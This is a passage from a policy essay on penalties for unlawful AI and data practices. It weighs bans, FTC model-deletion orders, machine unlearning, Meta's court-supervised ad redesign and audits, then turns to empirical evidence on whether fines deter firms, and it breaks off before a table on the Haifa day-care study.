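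The ban was due to last until about early 2029, but Rite Aid will have no shops for most of that time. CVS now runs 63 former Rite Aid locations, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The order binds Rite Aid's "successors and assigns", but it is unclear whether that includes a competitor that bought some of its shops out of bankruptcy.

Rite Aid's history is almost useless as evidence of specific deterrence. By its own account, the company had stopped using facial recognition years before the ban, so obeying the ban required no change in its behavior. It also went out of business about a year and a half after the judge signed the order. A ban can stop harm immediately, as supporters hope, only if the authority acts while the violation is still going on, and in this case the harm had ended in 2020.

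The ban could still have deterred other retailers. EPIC called the order a warning to companies, and Fight for the Future told businesses to stop using discriminatory facial recognition or "get ready to pay the price". Measuring any deterrent effect would require comparing how many retailers used the technology before and after December 2023, then separating the effect of the ban from those of bad publicity, new laws and better software. Publicity may have influenced Rite Aid itself more than the ban did. Biometric Update's *Rite Aid's proposed biometrics ban would sideline it for 5 years* recounts that Reuters published an investigation of the company's cameras in 2020. Rite Aid stopped using them that year, which suggests but does not prove that the investigation was the reason.

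### How much a ban deters

A ban costs a firm whatever it would have earned from the technology, so its cost can be compared with that of a fine. The company in the earlier example has a turnover of €500 million, gains €10 million from an unlawful use of AI and has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught. If the use is worth €4 million a year, the company made its €10 million in two and a half years, and a five-year ban would cost it €20 million.

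| Penalty | Cost if the company is caught | Expected cost at one in ten | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year ban | €20 million | €2 million | 50% |
| Maximum fine for a prohibited practice | €35 million | €3.5 million | 29% |
| Both | €55 million | €5.5 million | 18% |

The ban deters less than the fine, and even together they are not enough at one chance in ten. The table slightly overstates the ban's effect because the company loses the €20 million gradually. At an interest rate of 10%, that loss is worth about €15 million today.

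If the use is worth the same amount every year, that amount drops out of the calculation. A ban on its own then deters only if

p × length of the ban > length of the violation

If a firm has a one-in-ten chance of being punished, only a ban of more than 25 years would deter a violation that lasts two and a half years. Rite Aid used facial recognition for nearly eight years. On these assumptions, a five-year ban could not have made that use unprofitable, even if the company had been certain to get caught.

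The €20 million figure is also right only if a lawful version of the system would be just as profitable. The company has to stop the unlawful use anyway, so the ban adds only the loss of profit from the lawful version. If proper safeguards would reduce that profit to €1 million a year, a five-year ban adds only €5 million to the company's losses. If the company has already dropped the technology and doesn't plan to bring it back, the ban costs it almost nothing.

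When technology is changing quickly, a ban can harm a company beyond the lost profits. Biometric Update observed that Rite Aid would miss at least one generation of face-scanning technology. A company shut out of a more important kind of AI for five years might never catch up with its competitors.

Bans have two advantages as a deterrent. The regulator does not need to know how much a firm earns from a practice, because a ban costs the firm more if the practice earns more. Bans also work against some firms that are too small for fines to deter. In the earlier example, the maximum fine would not deter the small firm with a turnover of €20 million even if punishment were certain. A ban that cost this firm €4 million a year for five years would deter it if the chance of punishment exceeded 50%.

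The stronger argument for bans is incapacitation. Suppose ten companies use the same unlawful system, each does €6 million of harm a year, and the authority catches one of them. If the authority only fines that company, and the company thinks its chance of getting caught again is still one in ten, it has the same reason to break the law as before. In practice, the authority would probably watch it more closely. A ban would prevent €30 million of harm over five years if the company obeys. But the other nine companies carry on in either case, so incapacitation also depends on detection.

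### Rytr and bans that go too far

A ban can also stop lawful uses of a technology. This was one of the objections to the FTC's order against Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing assistant with more than 40 tools for drafting emails, song lyrics and other texts. One of the tools wrote product reviews. The FTC said its reviews contained specific details unrelated to what the user had typed in, so they would almost certainly be false if the user published them. The complaint alleged that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 draft reviews.

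In December 2024, the FTC voted three to two to approve a final order barring Rytr from selling any service dedicated to generating consumer reviews or promoted for that purpose.

Both commissioners who voted against the case thought Rytr had not broken the law. In his *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Ferguson wrote that people could use the tool to draft honest reviews as well as fake ones. If the possibility of misuse were enough, he argued, makers of pencils and printers would be breaking the law too. He would have supported action against a product that had no legitimate use, or against a seller that knew or had reason to know that a customer would use its product to deceive people.

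*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) pointed out that the FTC had no evidence that anyone had posted any of the reviews. Holyoak thought the ban went too far even if Rytr had broken the law, because the harm would come from customers misusing the tool rather than from the tool itself. Even an inaccurate draft could be useful. Someone reviewing a dog shampoo might not think to mention shedding until they saw it in the draft, and could then correct the details.

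The ban was narrower than these objections might suggest. Truth in Advertising noted that it did not affect Rytr's other services. As Holyoak acknowledged, Rytr had also stopped offering the review tool before the FTC announced the case, so this was another ban on something the firm had already given up. Her concern about other companies seems more serious, because they follow FTC settlements and some may drop lawful products for fear of similar treatment. This fits Cooter's theory that people respond mainly to where the law draws the line, which means that drawing it in the wrong place can do a lot of damage.

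A more precise order might have addressed both sides' concerns. The FTC could have limited the number of reviews per account, since one subscriber is unlikely to have an honest reason to draft 10,000. Or it could have required the tool to use only facts that the user supplied. Either restriction would hardly have affected people who write reviews occasionally.

The FTC set the order aside on 22 December 2025, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy, and Rytr consented. By then Ferguson was chairman, and the vote was two to nothing. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concluded that the complaint had not described a violation of Section 5, so the ban protected no one and placed an undue burden on AI innovation. That burden was contrary to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which had directed the agency to review its past orders. The commissioners did not decide whether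 such a ban would be too broad for a company that had broken the law.

The ban had lasted about a year. A long ban deters a firm less if the firm expects a future government to lift it. An authority would be much less likely to give back a fine it had already collected.

The Rytr ban probably wouldn't have prevented many fake reviews even if it had stayed in force, because anybody who wanted them could have used another chatbot. A ban on one seller does little when its competitors offer the same thing. The Rite Aid ban didn't have this problem, since customers in a Rite Aid shop were exposed only to Rite Aid's cameras.

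### Forbidding a practice to everyone

A general prohibition solves the problem of competitors by applying to all of them. It also lets legislators decide what is acceptable, as Bedoya thought they should. He said that the Rite Aid settlement was not an endorsement of biometric surveillance in shops, and urged legislators who wanted more protection to write it into law.

The EU's ban on nudifiers took effect on 2 December 2026. According to the text Jarovsky quotes, it covers realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or depict the person in sexually explicit activities, unless the person has explicitly consented to the material's creation. A parallel provision bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, with no exception for consent. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, the law protects adults with a property rule and children with an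 inalienability rule.

The EU rule also deals with the problem that divided the FTC over Rytr. Most image generators have many lawful uses, and the rule does not prohibit them if their providers have adequate safeguards. The safeguards must also correct misuse that the provider observes or that people report. A provider with such safeguards is not liable for images that users can produce only by making significant technical changes to the system. The rule does not cover edits to an existing picture that neither expose more of a person's intimate parts nor alter the sexual activity shown.

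This is stricter than Ferguson's test because it can apply even if the provider does not know that a particular customer will misuse the system. It is also less certain, because providers cannot be sure which safeguards are "reasonable and adequate" until authorities or courts have decided some cases. Until then, some companies may block lawful images out of caution, and others may do too little.

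The prohibition is enforced with fines, so it shares their weaknesses. The lower maximum for small and medium-sized firms applies here too, although slightly larger firms, which the EU calls small mid-caps, get it only for some other breaches. If a start-up with a turnover of €2 million earned €500,000 from a nudifier, it would still have €360,000 of that left after paying its maximum fine of €140,000. To stop a seller like this, an authority would have to order that particular firm to take the product off the market, and then make sure that it obeyed.

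## The case for corrective orders and mandated audits

Many systems that break the law also do something useful, which makes them worth repairing in a way that a nudifier is not. Meta's software decides which users see which adverts, and the Justice Department objected only to how it did this for housing adverts. Supporters of corrective orders want an authority to make the firm fix a system like this, have an outsider check the repair, and reserve fines and bans for firms that refuse.

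### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known version of this view is in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. They drew enforcement as a pyramid. Persuasion is the wide base, where the regulator does most of its work. The levels above it are warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the firm's licence and permanent loss of the licence. The regulator starts near the bottom, moves up if the firm does not cooperate, and comes back down once it does.

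Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that every firm calculates in the way Becker assumed. Some managers obey the law because they think they should, and a regulator who treats them as crooks may turn them into opponents who do the bare minimum. Others will take advantage of any regulator who only talks. The regulator usually can't tell in advance which kind of firm it is dealing with, so it starts with something mild and cheap and chooses its next step based on how the firm responds. Severe penalties matter even if the regulator rarely uses them, because they give firms a reason to settle at an earlier stage. The regulator also needs penalties in between, because if it can only send a letter or close the company, few firms will believe it is going to close the company.

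An authority enforcing the law on AI might first order a firm to fix the problem by a set date, then require an outside audit, then fine the firm, and ban it from using the technology only if all this failed. European data-protection authorities can already take most of these steps, and can warn or reprimand a firm before issuing an order or a fine.

The economic objection is that when a first violation brings only an order to comply, the firm pays no fine and loses nothing by trying. The company in the earlier example would keep its whole €10 million. The FTC is close to this position, because it usually cannot fine a company for a first breach. Supporters of the pyramid can reply that a regulator may start higher up when the offence is serious. But that concedes much of the objection, and the pyramid seems to suit firms that broke the law through carelessness much better than firms that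 did it for money. It also works best when the regulator deals with the same firm repeatedly. A factory inspector comes back every year, whereas an authority that discovers one unlawful AI system in ten may never look at the same firm again.

A corrective order can still hurt a firm financially if it takes away what the firm gained, as model deletion is meant to do.

### How model deletion works

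Training a model means adjusting a large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs are accurate enough. After that, the company no longer needs the training data, so it can obey an order to delete the data and still use or sell the model. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes the weights as the main asset a developer gets for its money, so an order that covers only the data may leave the company with most of what it wanted.

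A deletion order therefore follows the data into the models. The FTC's 2021 order against Everalbum is typical:

1. Find the tainted data. Everalbum had let users of its photo app believe that they controlled whether it used their pictures for face recognition, and that it deleted their pictures when they closed their accounts.
2. Trace the models built on it. The order covered any models or algorithms that the company had developed "in whole or in part" with the users' biometric information.
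3. Destroy those models, in this case within 90 days.
4. Certify the deletion in a written statement to the FTC, sworn under penalty of perjury.

Tracing which models used the data is probably the hardest part. A company may have used the same data in several models, used one model to help build another, and kept poor records of both. The computer scientist Jeremy Straub (2023), in *Algorithmic Disgorgement is Bad for Science and Society*, thinks that finding everything that benefited from the data may be impossible without such records. He also asks how the FTC could know that a company had fully complied. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, reported in January 2022 that it had deleted the models. Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* treats this as proof that FTC orders lead to the destruction of algorithms. The report is some evidence of deletion, because lying in a sworn statement is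 a crime, but it comes from the company itself.

The table shows the main FTC deletion orders that Wilf-Townsend lists, from Cambridge Analytica to Avast, which sold software to block online tracking and, according to the FTC, also sold its users' browsing data.

| Year of order | Company | Data at issue |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Cambridge Analytica | Facebook users' personal information, used to target adverts |
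| 2021 | Everalbum | Photographs, used to train face recognition |
| 2022 | WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) | Children's information from a weight-loss app |
| 2023 | Ring | Customers' video recordings |
| 2023 | Edmodo | Children's information from an educational service |
| 2024 | Rite Aid | Photos and videos of shoppers |
| 2024 | Avast | Browsing data |

The terms varied. Ring did not have to delete a model if deletion was technically infeasible, which is a large exception if the company gets to judge feasibility. Avast had to delete the models, pay $16.5 million and stop selling browsing data for advertising. In a 2023 case over children's voice recordings, the FTC let Amazon keep the models it had already trained for Alexa and only barred it from using the recordings to train future ones.

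When Wilf-Townsend wrote, the remedy was untested in court because the companies had not challenged the FTC's authority to impose it. He thinks it should survive the *AMG* ruling, because a deletion order involves no money and prevents future use of the model.

### Taking away the gain

Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, made the basic argument for deletion, that a company should not profit from data it collects illegally or from any algorithm it develops with that data. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a former FTC adviser, said in CyberScoop's *The FTC's biggest AI enforcement tool?* that large technology companies would hardly notice a few million dollars, but that "the data and the models are where the money is".

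Deletion also means the authority doesn't have to forecast what the model will earn, because the company loses those earnings whatever they turn out to be. Rohit Chopra, another commissioner, had raised a related objection in 2019, when the FTC fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube. He said the fine would not undo the value Google's algorithm had gained from being trained on that data.

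Some of the harm continues for as long as the model exists. Wilf-Townsend cites researchers who extracted more than 10,000 verbatim passages of training data from ChatGPT. A model can also use what it learned from one group of people to guess the health, religion or sexual orientation of others whose data nobody collected. A single fine for past conduct does not stop these harms, and the company will keep using the model if it still makes money.

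The more a company saves by breaking the law, the less the threat of deletion deters it. Suppose a company can build a model worth $100 million using data that it can either license for $5 million or take without permission. If there is a one-in-ten chance that an authority will make it delete the model, taking the data saves $5 million but costs $10 million on average, so the company makes more by buying the licence. If the licence costs $20 million, it makes more by breaking the law. If nobody will license the data, its only lawful option is to have no model, so the threat of deletion deters it very little, because it risks only the training costs.

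Deletion doesn't remove all of the company's gain either. The company keeps the money it made from the model before the order unless the authority takes that too. Straub notes that the company's employees remember what they learned and can build a replacement. Wilf-Townsend adds that a company can use an existing model to help train new ones, so the tracing has to cover later models too.

Supporters also expect deletion orders to improve how companies keep records. In *America's Next "Stop Model!"*, Hutson and Winters want businesses to face losing datasets, algorithms and models that cause harm or rest on illegally acquired data. Winters told CyberScoop that a company that had not tracked which data went into which product would probably have to delete more than one that had. That seems right, and it gives even a company that expects to obey the law a reason to keep good records, since it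 may later discover that a supplier broke the law.

### Destroying more than the gain

Suppose a company spent $100 million training a model, the model is worth what it cost, and 0.1% of the training data was unlawful. If all the data contributed equally, the unlawful part accounts for about $100,000 of the model's value. Deleting the model destroys the whole $100 million, a thousand times the gain. The reasoning that supports fines would justify a penalty that large only if authorities caught one violation in a thousand.

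Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, because the words "in whole or in part" cover a model however little of its training data was unlawful. He thinks the early cases were probably reasonable, since Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum had built specialised tools largely out of data they should not have had. With the largest language models, the unlawful share can be tiny. He calculates that Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.18 million tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with a reported 13 trillion in the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4. One estimate put the cost of training GPT-4 at about $78 million. If using Shakespeare's works had been illegal, their proportional share of that cost would have been about $7.

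Under a rule this strict, anyone who could show that a developer had unlawfully trained on one 500-word blog post could also threaten the developer's main product and demand a settlement far larger than the harm. A public agency might show restraint, but Wilf-Townsend doubts that private litigants would. Some have already asked for deletion, including The New York Times, which wants a court to order the destruction of OpenAI's models that incorporate its articles.

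A dataset's share of a model's training data, however, is only a rough guide to its share of the model's value. Christina Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025) gives the example of CoCounsel, a legal assistant that Thomson Reuters based on GPT-4 and trained further on more than 30,000 legal questions. Those questions are a tiny part of the model's training data, but they are probably the main reason lawyers pay for it. If a company had obtained such questions illegally, making it delete its specialised model might be fair.

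Wilf-Townsend would have judges first ask how much of a model's value comes from the unlawful data. If most of it does, deletion is usually appropriate. If not, a judge should consider whether the company knowingly broke the law, whether deletion would hurt it much more than keeping the model would hurt the victims, and whether a milder order would be enough. He compares this with cases in which a building extends onto a neighbour's land. Courts have often let the building stand and made its owner pay for the strip when the intrusion was small, the owner didn't know about it and removing it would be expensive.

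Margot Kaminski, who reviewed both Wilf-Townsend's and Lee's articles for Jotwell, worries that this test would again require courts to put a value on data, which deletion was meant to avoid. Wilf-Townsend answers that a rough estimate will often do. A court doesn't need an exact figure to see that one novel contributes very little to GPT-4, or that Cambridge Analytica's tools depended on Facebook data. This answer seems convincing in such extreme cases but less so in between, for example when a company further trains a general model on a mixture of lawful and unlawful data.

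Straub would usually have the offender release its model to the public rather than destroy it. When American authorities make insider traders give up their profits, he points out, they don't burn the money. Release would remove the offender's advantage over competitors and give everyone else some benefit from harm that has already happened. This might work for a model that predicts demand for electricity, but it would be a bad idea for a face-recognition model trained on pictures that people thought a company had deleted, because anyone could then use it. Straub would remove personal data before release and accepts deletion for algorithms with no public benefit, but a model can reveal personal data even if the dataset stays private.

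Deletion also fails if the company has already published the model's weights. Wilf-Townsend notes that an order against Meta over its Llama models, for example, would not reach the copies that other people have downloaded.

### Deletion that hits the wrong target

Lee's main objection is that authorities have started to use deletion for problems it doesn't fit. It made sense against Cambridge Analytica, which broke the law to get data for its models. Rite Aid's offence was the way it treated its customers, and the images it collected were a by-product. According to Lee, the order to delete models based on those images was no burden on the company, because it had bought its facial recognition from vendors and didn't develop models itself. Deletion also did nothing to stop employees from following or accusing people without good reason. But the FTC's order against Rite Aid also had provisions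 on the use of the technology, including the five-year ban.

Deletion can also fall on a company that did nothing wrong. A model developer may buy data that a supplier has falsely promised is lawful. If an authority then orders the developer to delete the model, the supplier loses nothing and has no reason to change. The developer's customers suffer as well. Lee imagines a tool for screening job applications that discriminates against women and runs on the same language model as another company's tool for summarising emails. Deleting the model would stop the discrimination but also break the email tool.

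She does think deletion can be right for a system that causes harm however its owner uses it. Amazon developed software to rate job applicants and found that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Engineers removed the effect of particular terms but could not be sure that the software wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and Amazon abandoned it.

Lee compares this kind of deletion with the recall of a dangerous product. Kaminski notes that recalls usually escalate from warning labels and small repairs to a halt in production and refunds, much like the enforcement pyramid. Lee also favors wider use of ordinary court orders. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission accused iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, of using software that automatically rejected older applicants. In a case like that, Lee argues, a court can forbid age discrimination and make the company interview the people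 it rejected. Such an order also covers discrimination by human recruiters and doesn't require the company to delete anything.

### Removing the data but keeping the model

Much of this dispute would disappear if a company could remove the unlawful data's influence from a finished model. Researchers call this machine unlearning. Ideally, it would produce the model the company would have had if it had never used the data.

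The only certain way to remove the influence of unlawful data from a model is to retrain it without that data, which for a large model can cost almost as much as the original training. A cheaper method is to divide the data into portions at the start, train a separate model on each and combine their answers. If one portion turns out to contain unlawful data, the company retrains only the model that used it. But the company has to choose this design before it knows whether it will need it, and the combined system may perform worse than a single model.

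Most methods for language models instead adjust the finished weights until the model stops producing the unwanted material. This takes little compute but is unreliable. Wilf-Townsend cites a 2024 evaluation which found that such methods generally failed to prevent leaks of private information and could make the model worse at other tasks. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2025) found that the material can also come back. Models treated with methods designed to preserve general performance still retained on average 21% of the material meant to be removed. Compressing the models by storing each weight less precisely, a routine way to make them cheaper to run, raised the figure to 83%. The unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding largely reversed it.

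So unlearning is not yet a workable substitute for deletion if the order requires the data's influence to be removed. An authority would also struggle to check the result, since a model that no longer produces a passage in response to one question may produce it in response to another. *Forget Me Not?* (Hutson, Whitney and Conrad) still describes unlearning as an emerging tool. Frazier and Lee (2026) discussed it on the *Scaling Laws* podcast in August as one possible alternative, alongside ordinary injunctions, further training and methods that trace an output back to the training data.

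Lee replies that an imperfect repair can still be better than destroying a model over a small amount of bad data. This is persuasive when the victim mainly wants the model to stop reproducing something, because a filter on the outputs may then be enough, even if it occasionally fails. For copyright cases, Wilf-Townsend suggests that the developer could pay a fee each time the model produces something too similar to the protected work. The developer would then have a reason to reduce such outputs by whatever method worked best. Somebody would still have to decide what is too similar and count how often it happened.

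### Meta's housing adverts

The 2022 settlement between Meta and the Justice Department is the best example of an order to redesign a system. It is a useful test of whether such orders work because the capped fine of $115,054 was too small to explain any change in Meta's software.

Even if an advertiser doesn't exclude anyone, Meta's software may show an advert mostly to one group because it predicts that those people are more likely to respond. The settlement compares the eligible audience, which is everyone the advertiser's choices allow to see the advert, with the actual audience, which is everyone Meta shows it to. Meta built what it calls the Variance Reduction System to bring the two closer together. Once enough people have seen a housing advert, the system estimates the actual audience's make-up by sex and by race or ethnicity, compares it with the eligible audience's, and adjusts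 how hard Meta tries to show the advert to different users. It repeats this while the advert runs.

The "variance" is the share of views that would have to move from one group to another for the actual audience to match the eligible audience. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but receive 58% of the views, the variance for sex is 8%.

The two sides did not require Meta to eliminate variance. They agreed on the proportion of adverts that had to stay below certain limits. Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, gave these results for race and ethnicity in a reporting period that began on 1 September:

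| Variance for estimated race or ethnicity | Share of adverts required | Share of adverts Meta achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 80.1% | 81.3% |
| 5% or less | 56.8% | 58.8% |

Meta narrowly met both targets, and almost one advert in five still had a variance above 10%. Guidehouse also confirmed that Meta had met its targets in the first reporting period, from January to April 2023, and did so again for January to April 2024, for sex as well as for race and ethnicity. Meta has since voluntarily extended the system to adverts for jobs and credit, which a small fine would probably not have achieved.

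Outside researchers were less impressed after testing the system with their own adverts, using only the tools available to any advertiser. Their paper, *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, confirms that the system reduces variance but finds that it also raises the cost of reaching each person. An advertiser with a fixed budget therefore reaches fewer people, so advertisers and the users who never see the advert bear some of the burden of Meta's compliance.

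The researchers also criticised the targets. The settlement counts views, not people, so showing the same advert five times to one Black user counts as much as showing it once to each of five. Meta can also close a gap by showing an advert less often to the group that was seeing more of it, which doesn't help anyone find housing. The researchers tried a simpler method that reached more people in every group at a lower cost. The choice of target was therefore the problem, more than any disobedience by Meta, because Meta could meet it without giving people much better access to housing. An authority that orders a redesign has to decide what to measure, and the firm will work towards that measure.

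The main weakness of corrective orders compared with fines is that officials have to design the remedy. Becker wanted fines partly to avoid this. After the settlement, the Justice Department needed about six months just to agree on the targets, even with a company that cooperated.

### RealPage and rent prices

By contrast, the settlement with RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords, mainly restricts the data that the software can use. The Justice Department sued in 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential information about their leases and that its software used this information to help them keep rents high. The two sides announced the settlement in November 2025, subject to court approval.

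Under its terms, RealPage may not use competitors' confidential data when its software recommends a rent. It may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old. It must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

In one respect, these rules are easier to check than Meta's targets, because a monitor can look at which data goes into the software without deciding what a fair rent would be. But rents could stay high even if RealPage obeyed every rule, for example because landlords had become used to following the software's advice. The settlement also included no fine. This is the pyramid's weak point again, because the order limits what RealPage can do next but lets it keep the profits it made from the practice over years.

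### How to set up an audit

Corrective orders like these depend on someone outside the firm who can tell whether it has obeyed. The firm usually pays this assessor, which saves public money but gives the assessor a reason to keep the client happy. The evidence on auditors' honesty in this position is not entirely reassuring.

Authorities try to limit the problem by controlling who gets the job. Meta proposed Guidehouse, and the Justice Department had to consent. In its data-security orders, the FTC typically lets the company find an assessor but can reject the choice. RealPage's monitor is more independent because the court appoints it, and the EU's AI Office can appoint auditors itself under the AI Act. The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms pay for a yearly audit. They can't hire a firm that has recently sold them other services related to the matters under audit,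 and they can't make the fee depend on the result. These last two rules seem worth copying everywhere because they cost almost nothing.

An assessor can check whether a firm followed a procedure, such as testing its software for bias every year, or measure the results. Checking a procedure is easier but doesn't show whether the procedure worked. Guidehouse measured results. For the first reporting period, it calculated the variance of each housing advert itself instead of accepting Meta's figures.

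Even then, the assessor can only test what the firm provides. Guidehouse said in a later report that disaggregated data from the period was not available, so it supplemented its analysis with an artificial dataset representing ten days of adverts. Such a dataset can show that Meta's formula works properly, but it is weaker evidence about what happened to real adverts. Meta may have had good privacy reasons for not keeping detailed records of users' estimated race, but the parties could still have agreed in advance on a secure sample for the assessor. Future settlements probably should include one.

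An audit can also be public or confidential. The Justice Department published Guidehouse's reports, so outsiders could see the targets, the results and the limits of the data. The FTC generally keeps its security assessments confidential. This protects trade secrets and hides a company's vulnerabilities from hackers, but the public must rely on the agency to notice a bad report. A firm can also produce one version for the regulator and another for the public. In March 2026, according to PPC Land (2026), Meta gave the European Commission a report on its compliance with the EU's Digital Markets Act, together with a public summary and a separately audited overview of how it profiles consumers.

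Finally, somebody has to decide what happens if the firm fails the audit. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that receives anything less than a clean opinion has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it will not. Meta's targets were part of a court-supervised settlement, so the Justice Department could have gone back to the judge if Guidehouse had reported a failure. New York City's law on hiring software is much weaker. Employers must get a bias audit every year and publish a summary, but the law sets no minimum score, so an employer can publish a terrible result and keep using the software unless someone sues it under a different law.

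## Do fines change how firms behave?

According to the economic argument, firms will break the law less if they expect to pay more for it. This is hard to test for AI misuse because a test needs records of violations as well as fines, and nobody has a complete list of unlawful AI systems. Better evidence comes from older kinds of regulation, where officials can at least count violations.

### Fines on paper mills

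In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied 217 large US pulp and paper mills, mainly in the 1990s. Each mill's permit limited its discharges of organic waste and suspended solids, and the mill had to report those discharges every month, so the two economists could see violations even where no inspector had visited.

Their data included 423 violations but only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000. They estimated how many violations each state would have had without a particular fine, accounting for differences such as the mills' size, the season and earlier emissions. One additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. If 2% of a state's mills would otherwise have exceeded their limits in a given month, about 0.7% did so after the fine.

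Fining one mill reduced violations by about 64% at mills in general, including those that were not fined. The fined mill improved only slightly more, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, so nearly all of the benefit was general deterrence.

The fines average about $2,700 per violation, counting violations that went unpunished, which hardly seems enough to make a large mill change its operations. Shimshack and Ward explain that a fine shows other mills how willing their regulator is to punish violations. Regulators left most violations unpunished, so until a neighbour was fined, a mill might reasonably have assumed that it would get away with one. Mills may also have feared bad publicity, or a larger fine next time.

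The size of the fine mattered much less than whether there was one. Violations fell by 0.11% for every 1% increase in the amount, so doubling a fine would reduce them by only about 7%. This is evidence against the theory that an authority can make up for a low chance of punishment by raising the fine. But the fines in the study ranged from $500 to $600,000, so it is weak evidence of what a fine of several hundred million euros would do.

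Regulators also issued mills 44 formal orders and notices that did not require payment. These had no detectable effect on violations, either at the mills that received them or at others in the state. This is evidence against starting at the bottom of the enforcement pyramid, but not against orders that cost a firm as much as deleting a model would.

Shimshack and Ward found that unusually bad periods at mills faded within about three months, while a fine arrived on average more than five months after the violation. The improvement after a fine is therefore unlikely to be just the end of a bad period. Mills are also unlikely to have started lying in their reports for fear of a fine, because employees could go to jail for false reporting, and mills in states that had recently issued a fine reported similar results whether or not an inspector was present. But the whole estimate still depends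 on 24 fines, which came from only eight of the 23 authorities in the study.

### Publicity about unsafe workplaces

Other firms can learn from a fine only if they hear about it. Johnson (2020) measured the effect of publicity in *Regulation by Shaming*, using a policy of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace-safety law. From 2009, OSHA's regional offices sent a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever the penalties from an inspection reached a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. In an earlier draft, Johnson (2017) gives the example of a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, that received $73,275 in penalties. OSHA issued a press release, and the local newspaper ran the story the same day.

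OSHA issues a press release about a workplace with penalties of $41,000 but not about one with penalties of $39,000, though the two are probably much alike. By comparing such workplaces, the economist Matthew Johnson could separate the effect of publicity from that of the penalty. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to achieve the same improvement. An earlier draft of Johnson's paper put this number at "at least 40", so the figure seems to depend a lot on the method of calculation, but even 40 inspections cost far more than a press release.

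Johnson could count violations only at workplaces that OSHA inspected, so the counts could mislead if the publicity changed where inspectors went (the online appendix to *Regulation by Shaming* discusses this). The improvement was probably real, though, because the press releases also led to fewer inspections triggered by serious accidents, and a company can't easily hide a death or the hospitalization of several workers.

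The press releases led other workplaces to improve only where trade unions were strong. *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, explains that bad publicity probably gives workers more leverage to demand safer conditions, and that unions help them use it.

This limits how far the study applies to AI. Competitors will probably hear about a large AI fine, since law firms write to their clients about such cases. But people harmed by an AI system may have much less leverage than a unionised workforce. Applicants rejected by hiring software do not know each other and do not work for the company. Customers misidentified by a facial recognition system can at least shop elsewhere.

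### Fines alone and in combination

The wider research on corporate crime is less encouraging than these two studies. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed quantitative studies of how laws, inspections and punishments affect violations by companies and their managers, and averaged the results where enough of them were comparable. The table shows the averages for companies from studies that measured a correlation. A positive number means that more enforcement went with fewer violations, and 1 would be a perfect correlation.

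| Type of enforcement | Results combined | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive sanctions, companies compared at one time | 10 | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Punitive sanctions, companies followed over time | 2 | −0.053 | −0.12 to 0.01 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections, at one time | 18 | −0.061 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Several types together, at one time | 6 | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

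Only the combinations had a statistically significant effect, and it was small. The correlation was 0.114, so differences in enforcement account for a little over 1% of the variation in violations. "Punitive sanctions" also includes penalties other than fines, such as putting a company on probation.

In *What Works?* (2016), Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 80 results in 58 studies. Combinations of measures consistently reduced violations by both companies and individuals. Regulatory policy was the only single measure that had a significant effect on companies, and it did not have one in every type of study. They recommend a mixture of interventions, which they compare to the responsive regulation that John Braithwaite advocates.

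The results do not show that fines fail alone but work in combination. The average for punitive sanctions (0.083) is only slightly below the average for combinations (0.114), and the two confidence intervals overlap almost completely. The estimate for combinations is just statistically significant and the one for punitive sanctions just misses, which is weak evidence of a difference between them. Fines alone could have no effect on companies, or they could work as well as a combination. Six results from studies that did not follow companies over time are also too few to show which combination to use. Braithwaite's *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) praised the review as "diligent and systematic" but noted that the studies behind it have limits.

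The findings on paper mills suggest one reason earlier research might have missed an effect. If a fine improves every mill in a state by about the same amount, a researcher who compares the fined mill with its neighbours will find almost no difference and may conclude that the fine did nothing. Shimshack and Ward say that previous studies of environmental enforcement looked only at the penalised plant. This can't be the full explanation, because Simpson and colleagues also found no effect of punishment in studies that compared whole areas, though they had only five such results.

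Better research might lower the estimates instead. Simpson and colleagues found that estimates of deterrence were usually higher in older studies than in newer ones. Where they could compare study designs, the estimates were lower in experiments than in other studies. But in many of the experiments, people said what they would do in an imaginary situation, which is very different from a company deciding whether to launch a product.

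### When a small fine makes things worse

The best-known evidence against fines comes from an experiment on parents rather than companies. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes arrived late and a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks of observation, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child, then a little under $3, for parents who came at least ten minutes late. The other four introduced no fine. At the start of week 17, the six centres dropped the fine.

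The table gives the average number of late pickups per centre per week, calculated from the results for each centre.

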